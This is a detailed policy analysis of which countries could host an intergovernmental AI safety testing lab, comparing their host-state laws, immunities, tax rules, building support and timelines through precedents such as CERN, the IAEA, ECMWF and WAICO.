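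Among the legal forms that don't require a treaty, a foundation with privileges granted by its host state is the best starting point, because its premises can be inviolable while the lab's treaty is still being drafted. An ordinary company would not have this protection, and a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) would mainly provide VAT exemption. The Global Fund waited almost three years for its headquarters agreement, although a host with suitable legislation might act faster. The founders could sign the host agreement before registering the foundation's first employee, and keep unreleased models out of the building until the agreement takes effect.

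## What European host countries could offer

Switzerland, Austria, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands all host international organisations. Any of them could give an AI safety lab most of CERN's protections if governments founded the lab by treaty. The six countries differ more in how they approve a headquarters agreement, what they can give a body that was not founded by treaty, and how much they pay towards buildings.

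### Six questions for six countries

The first table covers the legal basis for privileges, the bodies that qualify and the role of parliament.

| Country | Law behind the grant | Who qualifies | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Host State Act, 2007 | Thirteen classes of body, some without a treaty | Votes on the money, but need not vote on the agreement |
| Germany | Host State Act, 2019 | Treaty organisations, and three other classes with fewer rights | The upper house must consent |
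| Austria | Headquarters law, 2021, alongside treaties such as the IAEA's | Treaty organisations; the 2021 law also deals with conferences | The lower house approves treaties that change or add to statutes |
| United Kingdom | International Organisations Act 1968 | Organisations that Britain and at least one other state belong to; others get much less | Both Houses approve a draft order |
| France | A treaty with each organisation, as for EMBL | Treaty organisations such as EMBL and ITER | Passes a law that authorises approval |
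| Netherlands | A treaty with each organisation | Treaty organisations such as the International Criminal Court, and EU agencies | Approves the treaty, often by silence |

The second table covers taxes on salaries, help with buildings, and speed. The Swiss and German tax rules and the Swiss building loans come from general laws. The other entries each describe one organisation's case, so a new lab might get more or less.

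| Country | Tax on salaries | Help with buildings | Example and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Exempt; Swiss citizens only if the organisation has an internal tax | Interest-free loans for up to 50 years | Global Fund: 35 months from foundation to host agreement |
| Germany | Exempt for all nationalities, if there is an internal tax and every member state exempts them too | Rent-free offices for the European weather centre | Weather centre in Bonn: 9 months from selection to opening, 24 to signature |
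| Austria | Exempt at the IAEA, Austrians included | Vienna offices at a token rent for the IAEA | International Anti-Corruption Academy: 6 months from signing its treaty to entry into force |
| United Kingdom | Exempt at the weather centre, which has an internal tax | A £93 million headquarters for the weather centre | Square Kilometre Array: 22 months from signing its treaty to entry into force |
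| France | CERN staff in France leave their CERN pay off their tax returns | Land for CERN | ITER: 17 months from signing its treaty to a headquarters agreement in force |
| Netherlands | Exempt at a European space centre, but counted when setting the tax rate on other income | Free land and a loan of up to €200 million for the International Criminal Court | European Medicines Agency: 16 months from selection to the move |

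The times cover different stages, so they do not show which country is fastest. The medicines agency, for example, already had legal status under EU law when it moved from London to Amsterdam in March 2019.

### Switzerland's thirteen classes

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), usually called the Host State Act, lists what Switzerland may grant, including inviolable premises and archives, immunity from lawsuits, exemption from taxes and customs duties, and relief from entry and residence rules. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, decides case by case what each body receives. It can sign an agreement without a vote in parliament, but before granting privileges for a year or more it must consult the canton where the body will have its seat and the neighbouring cantons.

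Switzerland requires each body to have a non-profit purpose of international use, to work in international relations, and to be of special interest to the country. The body must also have a seat, a branch or activities there. A lab that did only technical research might struggle to meet the international relations requirement, but testing models for a group of governments would probably qualify as such work.

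Five of the thirteen classes could fit an AI safety lab:

- an intergovernmental organisation
- an international institution, which resembles an intergovernmental organisation, does similar work and has international recognition, for instance in a policy document that a group of states has adopted
- a quasi-governmental organisation, which operates in at least two states and whose members are mostly states or public bodies
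- an independent commission, which a group of states or Switzerland itself sets up for a limited time to examine an issue of international importance
- another international body, by way of exception, under Article 14

An independent commission might be the quickest way to start. Suppose eight governments gave a panel of evaluators two years to examine the dangers of frontier models. If the panel had broad political and financial support, Switzerland could give it protected offices while the governments negotiated a treaty. The Federal Council can let the foreign ministry grant temporary privileges. The panel's status would expire with its mandate, which would give the governments a deadline for the treaty.

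Article 14 is harder to use. The body must work closely with states, or with international organisations based in Switzerland, on tasks that would normally be theirs. It must also play a key role in an important area of international relations, have wide international recognition, and show that privileges would contribute substantially to its work. A new foundation created by universities and AI companies would have trouble proving wide recognition when it opens. A lab whose members were mostly governments would do better to apply as a quasi-governmental organisation. International non-governmental organisations cannot receive privileges under the act, though they can get subsidies.

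When the Federal Council signs a headquarters agreement with an immune organisation, Article 28 requires it to ensure that the organisation adopts suitable ways to settle contract disputes, other private claims, and disputes involving staff with immunity. The timing is right because the government still has bargaining power at that point. But the article does not expressly let an injured person enforce this duty, so someone in the position of the CERN tunnel's subcontractors might still have no remedy. The lab's agreement should therefore name the arbitrator and the procedure.

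The act also lets the government pay one-off or regular subsidies, lend staff, premises or equipment, order extra police protection, and provide interest-free building loans repayable within 50 years. A lab that borrowed 100 million francs and repaid 2 million a year would save 51 million francs in interest over the life of the loan, compared with borrowing at 2 per cent. Parliament still controls the budget for these loans.

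The act exempts Swiss citizens' salaries from tax only if their employer has an internal tax, provided that international law allows this condition. The act came two years after CERN's internal tax, so it cannot have been the original basis for exempting CERN's Swiss staff, but it now supports their exemption. An AI lab that wanted to hire Swiss researchers on the same terms as their foreign colleagues would need an internal tax from the start.

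A weakness of the Swiss offer is that the Federal Council monitors how organisations use their privileges and may revoke them or rescind the agreement if it finds abuse. A lab should insist that an arbitrator decide whether abuse has occurred before its premises lose protection.

### Germany's ordinance route

Before 2019, Germany had general rules only for United Nations offices and bodies linked to them. For any other organisation, it had to negotiate a seat agreement and then pass a separate statute, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2019), the committee report on the Host State Act. The report noted growing competition between countries for international bodies and cited the Swiss act as an example of what others offered.

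Under the German act, the government issues an ordinance that approves the organisation's arrival, brings the seat agreement into force and grants the privileges. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, must consent, but the Bundestag does not need to pass a law.

In the version that the committee recommended, a treaty organisation must satisfy four conditions:

1. Germany or the EU has recognised it.
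2. Most of its money comes from member states' budget contributions.
3. It has an adequate internal system of legal protection, or gives a convincing assurance that it will have one when it starts work.
4. It commits itself to a seat agreement with binding settlement of disputes with Germany.

The funding condition could limit an AI lab's income from companies. A lab with a budget of €100 million would not meet the condition if €55 million came from fees that developers paid for evaluations. Relying that heavily on developers would also make the lab look less independent, so the condition would benefit the lab somewhat.

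The German act offers terms similar to the IAEA's, even though the IAEA's are older. An organisation can make rules for its site that displace conflicting German law, unless the result would plainly violate basic principles of German law, especially fundamental rights. If the government thinks a rule goes too far, it has to take the question to dispute settlement. The IAEA has a similar power in Vienna, but without an express exception for fundamental rights. The committee also added a requirement to meet German minimum standards on employment and workplace safety.

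Section 8 solves much of the problem of borrowed model weights. It protects all documents, materials and archives that the organisation owns, uses or receives, whatever their form and whoever holds them. Weights on a cloud provider's server would very probably count as "materials", even if a developer owned them. Section 15 gives the organisation the right to use encryption and protects its official communications from censorship. It also makes those communications inviolable, which should rule out secret copying.

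Salaries are a bigger problem. Germany exempts them from tax for staff of every nationality once the organisation has an internal tax, though it can still count the exempt pay when it sets the tax rate on other income. The exemption applies only if all the member states have committed to exempting the salaries, so if the United States joined the lab and kept its right to tax American citizens, a Finnish researcher in Germany might lose her exemption too. The founders could ask the Bundestag for a special statute making an exception, but they would then lose the advantage of the ordinance route.

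Germany can also grant privileges to three kinds of body that do not qualify as treaty organisations. An international institution, whose members are all states, international organisations or other subjects of international law, can receive nearly the full set of privileges. A quasi-intergovernmental organisation can include companies as members, provided that public members hold the decisive majority of votes and pay a substantial share of the costs. Its premises, archives and communications can be inviolable, as can those of the third kind, "other international bodies". But a quasi-intergovernmental organisation's status does not include general immunity from lawsuits, and it gets only the tax relief that German charities get.

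This arrangement is better for outsiders than CERN's. A hospital harmed by a leaked model could sue the lab in a German court, while the police could not enter the server room without consent. Collecting damages would be harder because section 6 also protects the organisation's property from seizure, which is another reason to require insurance.

The ordinance route shortens only the last stage of the process. The EU-LAC Foundation, which promotes relations between Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, started in Hamburg in October 2011 as a foundation under German law. Its members had always wanted an international organisation and chose a foundation only to begin work sooner, according to the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zu dem Abkommen zwischen der Regierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023). In 2016 they signed a treaty to convert it, and the treaty took effect in May 2019. Germany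 signed the seat agreement in May 2023, more than eleven years after the foundation opened. An AI lab that started as a foundation and planned to convert later could face a similar wait.

### Austria, Britain, France and the Netherlands

Austria's headquarters law, the Amtssitzgesetz, dates from 2021. The Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz zur Stärkung Österreichs als internationaler Amtssitz- und Konferenzstandort* combined it with changes to seven other laws, on subjects such as the employment of foreigners, residence, tax refunds and citizenship. Foreign researchers are most likely to have practical problems in these areas. The government's explanatory notes, also published by Parliament, describe the law as a flexible instrument for attracting organisations.

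The strongest evidence of Austrian generosity is still the IAEA's 1957 agreement, which grants priority for electricity, protection against interception and tax exemption for Austrian staff. Austria also charges the United Nations bodies in the Vienna International Centre, including the IAEA, a token rent. But these organisations belong to the United Nations system or have close links to it. A lab with fifteen members and no such link would have less bargaining power.

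Britain's International Organisations Act 1968 is narrower than the Swiss and German acts. Its main power covers organisations that Britain and at least one other state have joined. Ministers draft an order, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The order can grant immunity, inviolable premises and archives, and tax relief, but no more than an international agreement requires Britain to give. Negotiators therefore have to put every privilege and immunity the lab needs into the treaty or the host agreement.

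The main power in Britain's International Organisations Act 1968 does not cover a foundation without a treaty, even if eight governments fund it. For an international organisation that Britain has not joined, the act offers legal capacity and some tax relief, but not immunity or inviolable premises. The British government could still host a lab run by such a foundation, but the police could search it with a warrant.

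France approves headquarters agreements the same way it approves other important treaties. Parliament took more than a year to authorise the agreement with EMBL. EMBL accepted broad French security powers, and ITER accepted French nuclear law. On this record, France is willing to host very large scientific projects but keeps more control over them than Austria or Germany does.

The Dutch government also concludes a separate treaty with each organisation. Parliament can approve the treaty tacitly, unless either chamber, or a fifth of either chamber's members, asks for an explicit vote within 30 days. The Netherlands offered the International Criminal Court free land for its permanent building and a loan of up to €200 million to build it, over 30 years at 2.5 per cent interest. The court's trouble with American sanctions is a weak argument against the Netherlands as a host, because a lab in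 Bonn or Vienna would depend on many of the same banks and software companies.

### A weather centre with three hosts

The recent moves of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are the best available evidence of what European governments will give a computing-heavy organisation when they have to compete for it. ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that depends heavily on supercomputers. According to Physics World, it has 35 member and cooperating states and about 500 staff, and it produces global forecasts four times a day. Its headquarters are in Reading, England, its data centre is in Bologna and its newest office is in Bonn.

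ECMWF first sought a site for a new data centre, because it needed ten times as much computing capacity and the Reading site could not expand enough. GÉANT (2020), the European research network, reported that seven sites competed to host the centre. Three were in England, including Reading, and the others were in Luxembourg, Finland, Iceland and Italy. On 1 March 2017, ECMWF's council of member states authorised talks with Italy. On 22 June it authorised the Director-General to sign agreements with the Italian government and the Emilia-Romagna region, according to ECMWF's *Press kit* (2017).

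Italy set aside €50 million for the data centre from its 2017 budget, according to ASTER's *Bologna to host the data centre of the European Centre*. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2017) put the total investment at €100 million. The region provided the land, the design and a former tobacco factory, and promised to deliver a working data centre.

Italy was supposed to finish a new data centre for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) by the second quarter of 2019. *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy*, by Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues, reports that contractors started work only in December 2018 and finished by the end of 2021. The centre was about two and a half years late. A weather service can keep using its old computer, with some loss of accuracy. An AI lab in the same position might be unable to run the models it was supposed to test.

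The second move came after Britain left the European Union. ECMWF runs parts of EU programmes such as Copernicus, which monitors the climate and the atmosphere, and from 2021 it could no longer do that work in Britain. The German transport ministry, BMDV, submitted a bid for Bonn on 1 October 2020, and ECMWF's council chose the city on 9 December.

Germany offered furnished, rent-free offices for 150 people inside the environment ministry (ECMWF, 2020). The office opened in September 2021, nine months after the decision. Germany could move this quickly because the government already had part of a building available. A lab that tests AI models should be more careful about accepting rooms in a ministry, where the host may control the doors, the guards and the cables.

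ECMWF and Germany signed the host agreement on 9 December 2022, two years after ECMWF's council chose Bonn. The German government sent the necessary ordinance to the Bundesrat on 29 March 2023. ECMWF therefore worked in Bonn for at least a year and a half before the agreement took effect. It already had privileges in Germany under a protocol that its members had signed in 1973. A new AI lab would have no such protocol unless its founders brought one into force first, so its files could be searched under a warrant until its host agreement took effect.

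The permanent offices are taking longer. ECMWF (2021) expected construction to run from 2023 to 2025, and an ECMWF announcement had set the move for 2026. The City of Bonn now expects the 17-storey tower, which will have room for up to 360 employees, to be handed over in 2027.

The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zu dem Abkommen vom 9. Dezember 2022* (2023) lists the costs. The transport ministry will pay the rent, about €7.3 million a year for 30 years, or €219 million in total. This is roughly €20,000 a year for each place in the tower. The federal government also budgeted €6.6 million for planning and €2.3 million for fitting out the building, and it will pay ECMWF's running costs in the new offices for the first five years. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia added €3 million for moving staff and €90,000 a year for a visiting professorship.

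The government justified the expense by arguing that international bodies and their staff usually spend more in the country than it costs to attract them, but it gave no separate estimate for ECMWF. The argument may hold for a few hundred well-paid employees who spend their salaries locally. It is weaker for a data hall, where few people work and much of the money goes on electricity and imported chips.

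Britain kept ECMWF's headquarters. According to ECMWF, Britain's science department is paying for the new £93 million building at the University of Reading, which should be ready in early 2027 and will hold up to 300 people. Britain had lost the data centre and the work on EU programmes, so it had good reason to spend money on keeping the rest.

### What the Bonn agreement would give a lab

The German government told the Bundesrat that the terms in Bonn matched those ECMWF had negotiated in Reading, and that the centre would not have come without them. The agreement is therefore evidence of what two of the six countries accept. Several of its clauses would suit an AI lab well:

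- The premises include any buildings that ECMWF possesses and uses under the agreement, whoever owns them. Officials need the consent of the head of the Bonn office to enter, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- ECMWF gets electricity, water and online services on terms at least as good as those of the highest federal authorities in Bonn, and the same priority when supplies fail.
- It must carry liability insurance under German law. The government's explanation gives direct claims by injured people against the insurer as one aim.
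- Staff who cannot use German labour courts can go to an appeals board, which must meet the usual standards for international organisations.
- Disputes between Germany and ECMWF go to arbitration if talks fail, and so do accusations that the centre has abused its privileges.

The German government's summary of its 32-article agreement with ECMWF mentions no general exception for national security, whereas the agreements with CERN and the IAEA include one. ECMWF must cooperate with the authorities on public safety, but this duty does not give the police a right to enter. Germany may have seen little need for a security exception at a weather centre, but it would probably ask for one from a lab that stored models capable of breaking into government networks.

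Another clause obliges everyone with privileges to stay out of Germany's internal affairs. Weather forecasts seldom raise that issue, but if an AI lab reported that a German company's model was dangerous while the Bundestag was debating a law on such models, a minister could accuse the lab of interference. The lab's agreement should state that publishing or sharing a safety finding never counts as interference.

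ECMWF also received less than the German act allows. The article of its agreement that puts the premises under the centre's "authority and control" does not mention a power to make rules that override German law. The ordinance grants privileges only to the extent shown in the agreement, so ECMWF probably does not have that power. An AI lab that wanted it would have to negotiate for it.

ECMWF's agreement with Germany lasts as long as the organisation's founding treaty and 1973 protocol apply to Germany. Neither side can end it alone by giving notice, so Germany would have to leave ECMWF to escape its obligations. This is better protection than the two years' notice in CERN's agreement with Switzerland.

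### What governments have said about AI

A law that permits privileges does not commit a government to grant them. One aim of the Swiss act is to promote Swiss bids, and the German committee described Germany as actively advertising itself as a seat. Austria's government wanted to develop Vienna as a centre for security and sustainability, with a focus on energy, development and climate diplomacy. An AI safety lab could fit under security, but these are general invitations, and in none of them does a government promise such a lab a building or an agreement.

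The Dutch government published the September 2026 call for a new international body, and Britain and France signed the Paris declaration on common evaluations, but neither statement was an offer to host a safety lab. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the backers of the European Future AI Lab, whose location was still undecided in February 2026. The choice of site may show what a government will pay to attract AI researchers. It will show less about whether a government would grant immunity, because the Future AI Lab is meant to develop models for Europe, not to investigate the host's companies.

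The founders of a safety lab could find out more by holding a competition, as ECMWF did. Each government's bid should include a draft host agreement, a delivery date for the building, compensation if it is late, and a guaranteed supply of electricity. ECMWF chose Bonn before signing the legal terms, which was fairly safe because its 1973 protocol had already settled many of them. A new lab would lose much of its bargaining power once it announced its choice.

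### Ranking the six countries

This ranking is for a lab that governments create by treaty. It compares what each country could offer with the terms CERN and the IAEA received, and gives more weight to recent agreements.

| Rank | Country | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germany | A statute close to the IAEA's terms, and a recent agreement with ECMWF | One member state could spoil the salary exemption for everyone |
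| 2 | Switzerland | CERN's terms, a broad statute and interest-free loans | A wide security exception in CERN's agreement |
| 3 | Austria | The IAEA's terms, still the strongest of the older agreements | Austria gave them in 1957 to an agency linked to the United Nations |
| 4 | United Kingdom | ECMWF's terms and its new headquarters | EU-funded work may have to go elsewhere |
| 5 | Netherlands | Land and a large loan for the International Criminal Court | Each organisation needs its own treaty |
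| 6 | France | Very large sites for CERN and ITER | EMBL's agreement leaves France broad security powers |

Germany's lead over Switzerland is small and depends on who joins. If the United States joined but refused to exempt its citizens' salaries, Switzerland would probably be the better host, because the Swiss act does not make the exemption depend on what other members do. Founders who care most about overriding national technology law might prefer Austria, which has already granted that power to an organisation.

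The ranking changes for a foundation that wants protection before its treaty is ready. Switzerland comes first because it can give such a body both immunity and tax exemption. Germany is second because it can protect the premises and files of a quasi-intergovernmental organisation while leaving it open to lawsuits. Some governments and most potential victims of an accident might prefer Germany's arrangement. Britain would be third because it could offer a building and staff but not inviolability.

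The lab could divide its sites between countries. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts keeps its headquarters, computers and EU work in three countries, so no single government can shut down the whole organisation by closing a site. An AI safety lab could put its main offices in Geneva and its data hall in Germany, with enough computing power at each site to finish an urgent evaluation. It would need two host agreements, and moving models across the border would raise export control questions.

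## What host countries outside Europe could offer

The United States, Canada and Singapore each have a statute, much like Britain's, that lets the executive grant privileges by order. China negotiates each agreement separately, as France and the Netherlands do, but has recently moved much faster than either. It is also the only one of the four setting up an intergovernmental organisation for AI on its territory.

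### The United States: designation by the president

Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, an organisation can have privileges only if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an act of Congress that authorises or funds its participation, and the president then designates the organisation by executive order. Congress therefore has a say in whether the country joins, but not in whether the president grants the privileges.

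A foundation created by eight other governments would not qualify, even if the president wanted to host it. Congress can make exceptions by naming a body in the act, as it did for the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law.

Designation gives an organisation legal capacity, inviolable archives and some tax and customs relief. Its property is immune from search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it, which would protect servers that a lab owned in a commercial data hall. The act doesn't make premises inviolable as such, so a rented office would need a headquarters agreement for that protection. The organisation has only the limited immunity from suit that the Supreme Court described in *Jam*, unless a treaty grants more.

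The president can also designate an organisation without granting it every privilege. President Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, in 1983, but withheld immunity from search and the inviolability of archives, the two protections that an AI safety lab would need most. President Obama granted both in December 2009.

A president can later limit or withdraw any privilege, or revoke the designation, because of abuse "or for any other reason". The act sets no notice period and provides no arbitration. The secretary of state can also decide that one person's presence is undesirable, and that person loses all protection after a reasonable time to leave the country. A government that disliked an evaluator's report could therefore remove the evaluator's protection without acting against the rest of the lab.

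President Trump's withdrawals from international bodies show how quickly American participation can end. In January 2025 he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system. One was the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which President Obama had designated in 2015 under the 1945 act.

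Two others on the list, UN Women and the UN Population Fund, have their headquarters in New York. They keep their immunity under the UN's treaties, as UNRWA did in the New York lawsuit. Those treaties would not protect a free-standing lab in San Francisco. Once the United States left, the lab would no longer meet the act's participation requirement and would have to rely on whatever protections remained in its headquarters agreement.

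The founders could reduce this risk by stating in the headquarters agreement that it continues for as long as the lab stays, even if the United States leaves the founding treaty. They should also ask Congress to approve the agreement, as it approved the UN's in 1947, because a lab that relied on an executive order alone would need the support of each new president.

Foreign staff pay no US federal income tax on salaries from a designated organisation, but American citizens do. A green card holder who takes such a job normally has to choose between the tax exemption and permanent residence, because she can keep the card only by waiving the privileges. Many foreign AI researchers in California have green cards, so the exemption would attract fewer of them than one might expect.

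The most generous American help with a building came in 1948, when Congress lent the UN $65 million interest-free to build its New York headquarters on land that John D. Rockefeller Jr. had paid for.

Designation can take months or years. The United States joined IRENA in 2011, and Obama's order came more than four years later. The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization in March 1995 to supply nuclear reactors to North Korea, with offices in New York, and President Clinton designated it about 13 months later, in April 1996. The Korean organization is the closer comparison for an AI lab because it was a small technical body that a few governments wanted to start quickly.

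### Canada: the UN's terms by cabinet order

Canada's Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act of 1991 lets the cabinet grant privileges by order, without a vote in Parliament. It covers intergovernmental organisations with at least two member states, "whether or not established by treaty". Unlike the main British power and the American act, it does not require the host country to take part in the organisation.

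That wording would help a lab whose founders wanted to start before they had ratified a treaty. Eight governments could set up a joint body through a written arrangement and ask for an order. A foundation with universities and companies as members would probably not qualify, because it would not be intergovernmental.

The order can give the organisation the privileges in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. These include immunity from every form of legal process, inviolable premises and archives, exemption from direct taxes, and the right to use codes. The organisation's property is immune from search wherever it is and whoever holds it. The cabinet can grant all or only some of these privileges, so the lab's negotiators should settle the text of the order along with the headquarters agreement.

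A small difference in the wording of an order can decide a lawsuit. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, near Halifax, has immunity under its order only to the extent that its functions require. When a senior official sued over his dismissal, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2013 that the organisation was immune from his wrongful dismissal claim, because it had to be able to manage its senior staff without interference. But he could sue for the separation payment promised in its staff rules, since paying it would not interfere with the organisation's work.

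The Canadian court also held that the immunity applied even though there was no other forum for the dismissal claim. A dismissed whistleblower could therefore be worse off in Canada than in Germany or France, where the European Court of Human Rights treats alternative remedies as a material factor. A lab in Canada should accept the ILO Administrative Tribunal's jurisdiction in its founding treaty so that staff have a forum for such claims.

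The main example in Montreal is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Its 1990 headquarters agreement gives it inviolable premises and the same immunity from suit as foreign states. Canadian law, like American law, lets people sue foreign states over commercial activity, so ICAO's immunity looks narrower than the 1991 act allows. An AI lab that tested models for a fee should ask for the UN convention's wording instead of ICAO's.

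Canada pays most of the cost of ICAO's building. In 2013 Qatar offered to move the agency to Doha, then dropped the bid, and Canada agreed to terms that keep the headquarters in Montreal until 2036. Qatar's offer probably strengthened ICAO's bargaining position.

Exempting salaries from tax is less straightforward. When Canada joined the UN convention, it reserved the right to tax its own citizens living in Canada. Its tax rules nevertheless let employees of the UN and its specialised agencies, including Canadians, deduct their official pay. An AI lab's employees could not do this unless the government extended the rule to the lab. Quebec also levies its own income tax, so a lab in Montreal would need the province's agreement too.

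Suppose a lab in Montreal employs 100 Canadians at an average salary of C$150,000, taxed at an average rate of 35 per cent. The federal and Quebec governments would collect C$5.25 million a year in income tax, much of it funded by other members' contributions. Amending the tax regulations would be enough to remove the federal tax, so it is reasonable to ask for this in a bid.

Canada exempts some foreign staff of the World Anti-Doping Agency from tax, although the agency is a private foundation under Swiss law. Governments and sports bodies share its board. It chose Montreal for its headquarters in August 2001 and opened the office the following April. Canadian tax rules name the agency and limit the exemption to foreigners who moved to Canada to work for it, so its Canadian staff pay tax as usual. The exemption does not confer immunity. A lab on the same terms could recruit abroad more cheaply,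 but it could not refuse police with a warrant entry to its server room.

The NATO Climate Change and Security Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre that several allies run together, is newer and more similar to an AI safety lab. Canada proposed it in June 2021, and it opened in Montreal in 2023. The centre could build on NATO's existing treaties, so a new AI organisation would probably take longer to open.

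### Singapore: from company to international organisation

Singapore's International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act of 1948 follows an old British model. The president, acting on the cabinet's advice, makes an order for each organisation, so Parliament does not have to pass a separate act. The order can grant immunity from suit, inviolable premises and archives, and relief from taxes. It can also give staff immunity for their official acts and exempt their salaries from income tax.

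Each order determines which staff qualify. A lab that wants the exemption to cover Singaporeans as well as foreigners should have that written into its host agreement before the government drafts the order. Otherwise, a Singaporean and a foreigner in the same job could take home different amounts.

The most useful precedent in Singapore is the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO). It monitors the economies of China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and helps them respond to financial crises. AMRO opened as a Singapore company in 2011. Its members signed a treaty in October 2014 to turn it into an international organisation, and the treaty took effect in February 2016.

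Like an AI safety lab, AMRO receives sensitive information from governments and may then have to tell a member, possibly Singapore, that its policies are risky. China and Japan accepted Singapore as the host, although each has reason to worry about the other's influence. The example is weaker on physical security, because a confidential forecast loses much of its value within months, while a copied AI model can remain dangerous for longer.

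AMRO was a company for nearly five years before its treaty took effect, and it could hire staff and publish research during that time. The Square Kilometre Array took about twice as long to go from company to treaty organization.

Singapore also paid for a building for Interpol. Interpol's General Assembly approved a second major site there in November 2010, and the Interpol Global Complex for Innovation opened officially in April 2015. It houses work on cybercrime, including a digital forensics laboratory. Singapore therefore already hosts an international body that handles malicious software and evidence from many police forces, which is closer to AI testing than AMRO's work is.

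### China and the organisation in Shanghai

China has no general host-state law comparable to those of Switzerland or Germany. Its 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges leave the status of United Nations bodies and their officials to treaties and agreements. The income tax law likewise exempts pay that an international agreement exempts, whatever the employee's nationality. A lab could in principle obtain any terms China would agree to, but no statute would guarantee it minimum privileges.

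Important treaties, including those that depart from Chinese statutes, go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions. The committee usually acts quickly, as it did most recently with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

After WAICO's signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

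On 6 November, less than four months after the signing, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its one-sentence decision, which appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), approves the agreement and adds no terms about privileges.

China was the first signatory to approve the agreement. The spokesman described the organisation as still under preparation, although Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) had reported a formal launch in July. The launch was a political event, and the organisation's legal powers depend on the agreement taking effect and on which countries ratify it.

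WAICO is independent of the United Nations, according to Caixin Global, so the UN's conventions on privileges do not automatically protect it, even though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. It will need its own terms on privileges in its founding agreement, a headquarters agreement or both.

Public descriptions so far contain little about such terms. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions no immunities. IT之家's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026) relays a more detailed description from Chinese state television, which lists the agreement's contents as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The list does not include privileges, but it is not meant to be complete.

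This silence would be normal at such an early stage. CERN's convention also left most of the subject to later agreements. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank by treaty in July 2014, and the bank signed its headquarters agreement with China 19 months later, in February 2016. If WAICO took as long, it would sign its agreement in early 2028.

A headquarters agreement for WAICO would be the first written for an intergovernmental AI organisation, but its value as a model for a safety lab would depend on what WAICO does. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. State television's account lists help for developing countries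 first and includes joint research among the methods. It also includes a promise that membership will not bring unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development.

WAICO's stated purposes would probably cover a shared research project or a library of open models. They fit poorly with secret tests of an unreleased model, and even less well with a finding that a member's leading company should not release it. If WAICO's tax relief and property protection were limited to its stated purposes, as CERN's tax relief is, a safety lab could not rely on them just by becoming a WAICO department. It would need its own purposes clause and an agreed rule on who may see the results.

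Shanghai's terms would also have to cover the lab's Chinese suppliers. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Even if a headquarters agreement kept officials out of the lab, the company running its data hall could still be obliged to help them. The United States can also compel its cloud companies to hand over data, so a lab in either country should insist on a clause that bars the host from giving such orders to the lab's suppliers.

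China has supplied headquarters buildings to international organizations. Shanghai provided the New Development Bank with a permanent headquarters tower in 2021. In Hong Kong, the government converted a former police station for the International Organization for Mediation, a body for settling disputes between states and between investors and states.

The mediation organisation also opened unusually quickly, less than five months after countries signed its convention. Thirty-three countries signed on 30 May 2025, the convention took effect on 29 August, and the organisation opened on 20 October. However, it needed meeting rooms and a small staff, and a building full of specialised computers would take longer to set up no matter how quickly the members ratified.

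If China were willing to host the lab, Hong Kong would have a legal advantage over Shanghai. Hong Kong has its own ordinance on the privileges of international organisations, which lets the local government give the terms of a headquarters agreement the force of law. Judges could then apply those terms directly in a dispute between the lab and the police or the tax office.

### What South Korea and the Emirates have offered

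South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have beaten European cities in competitions to host international organisations. Those were climate and energy bodies, but the two countries' offers suggest what an open competition to host an AI safety lab might attract.

In October 2012 the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for climate projects, chose the Korean city of Songdo over rivals that included Bonn and Geneva. South Korea had offered free office space and money for the fund's early years. The two sides signed a headquarters agreement in June 2013. It took effect that August, ten months after the fund chose Songdo, which was considerably faster than ECMWF's agreement for Bonn.

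A United Nations climate conference created the Green Climate Fund by a decision rather than a founding treaty, so the fund needed South Korea to recognise its legal personality. A lab could use the same method to obtain a legally protected building within a year, but protection in other countries has required separate agreements, as it did for the Global Fund.

In June 2009, IRENA's members chose Abu Dhabi over Bonn and Vienna for the agency's headquarters. The Emirates' bid included a rent-free headquarters and $350 million in loans for renewable energy projects in developing countries. Germany, which had led the effort to found the agency, received an innovation centre in Bonn, and Vienna received a liaison office.

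The IRENA bargain has some appeal for an AI safety lab because the losing bidders still got part of the organisation. But members can overlook weak legal terms when a bid comes with money, and the $350 million would not have given the building any legal protection against police entry.

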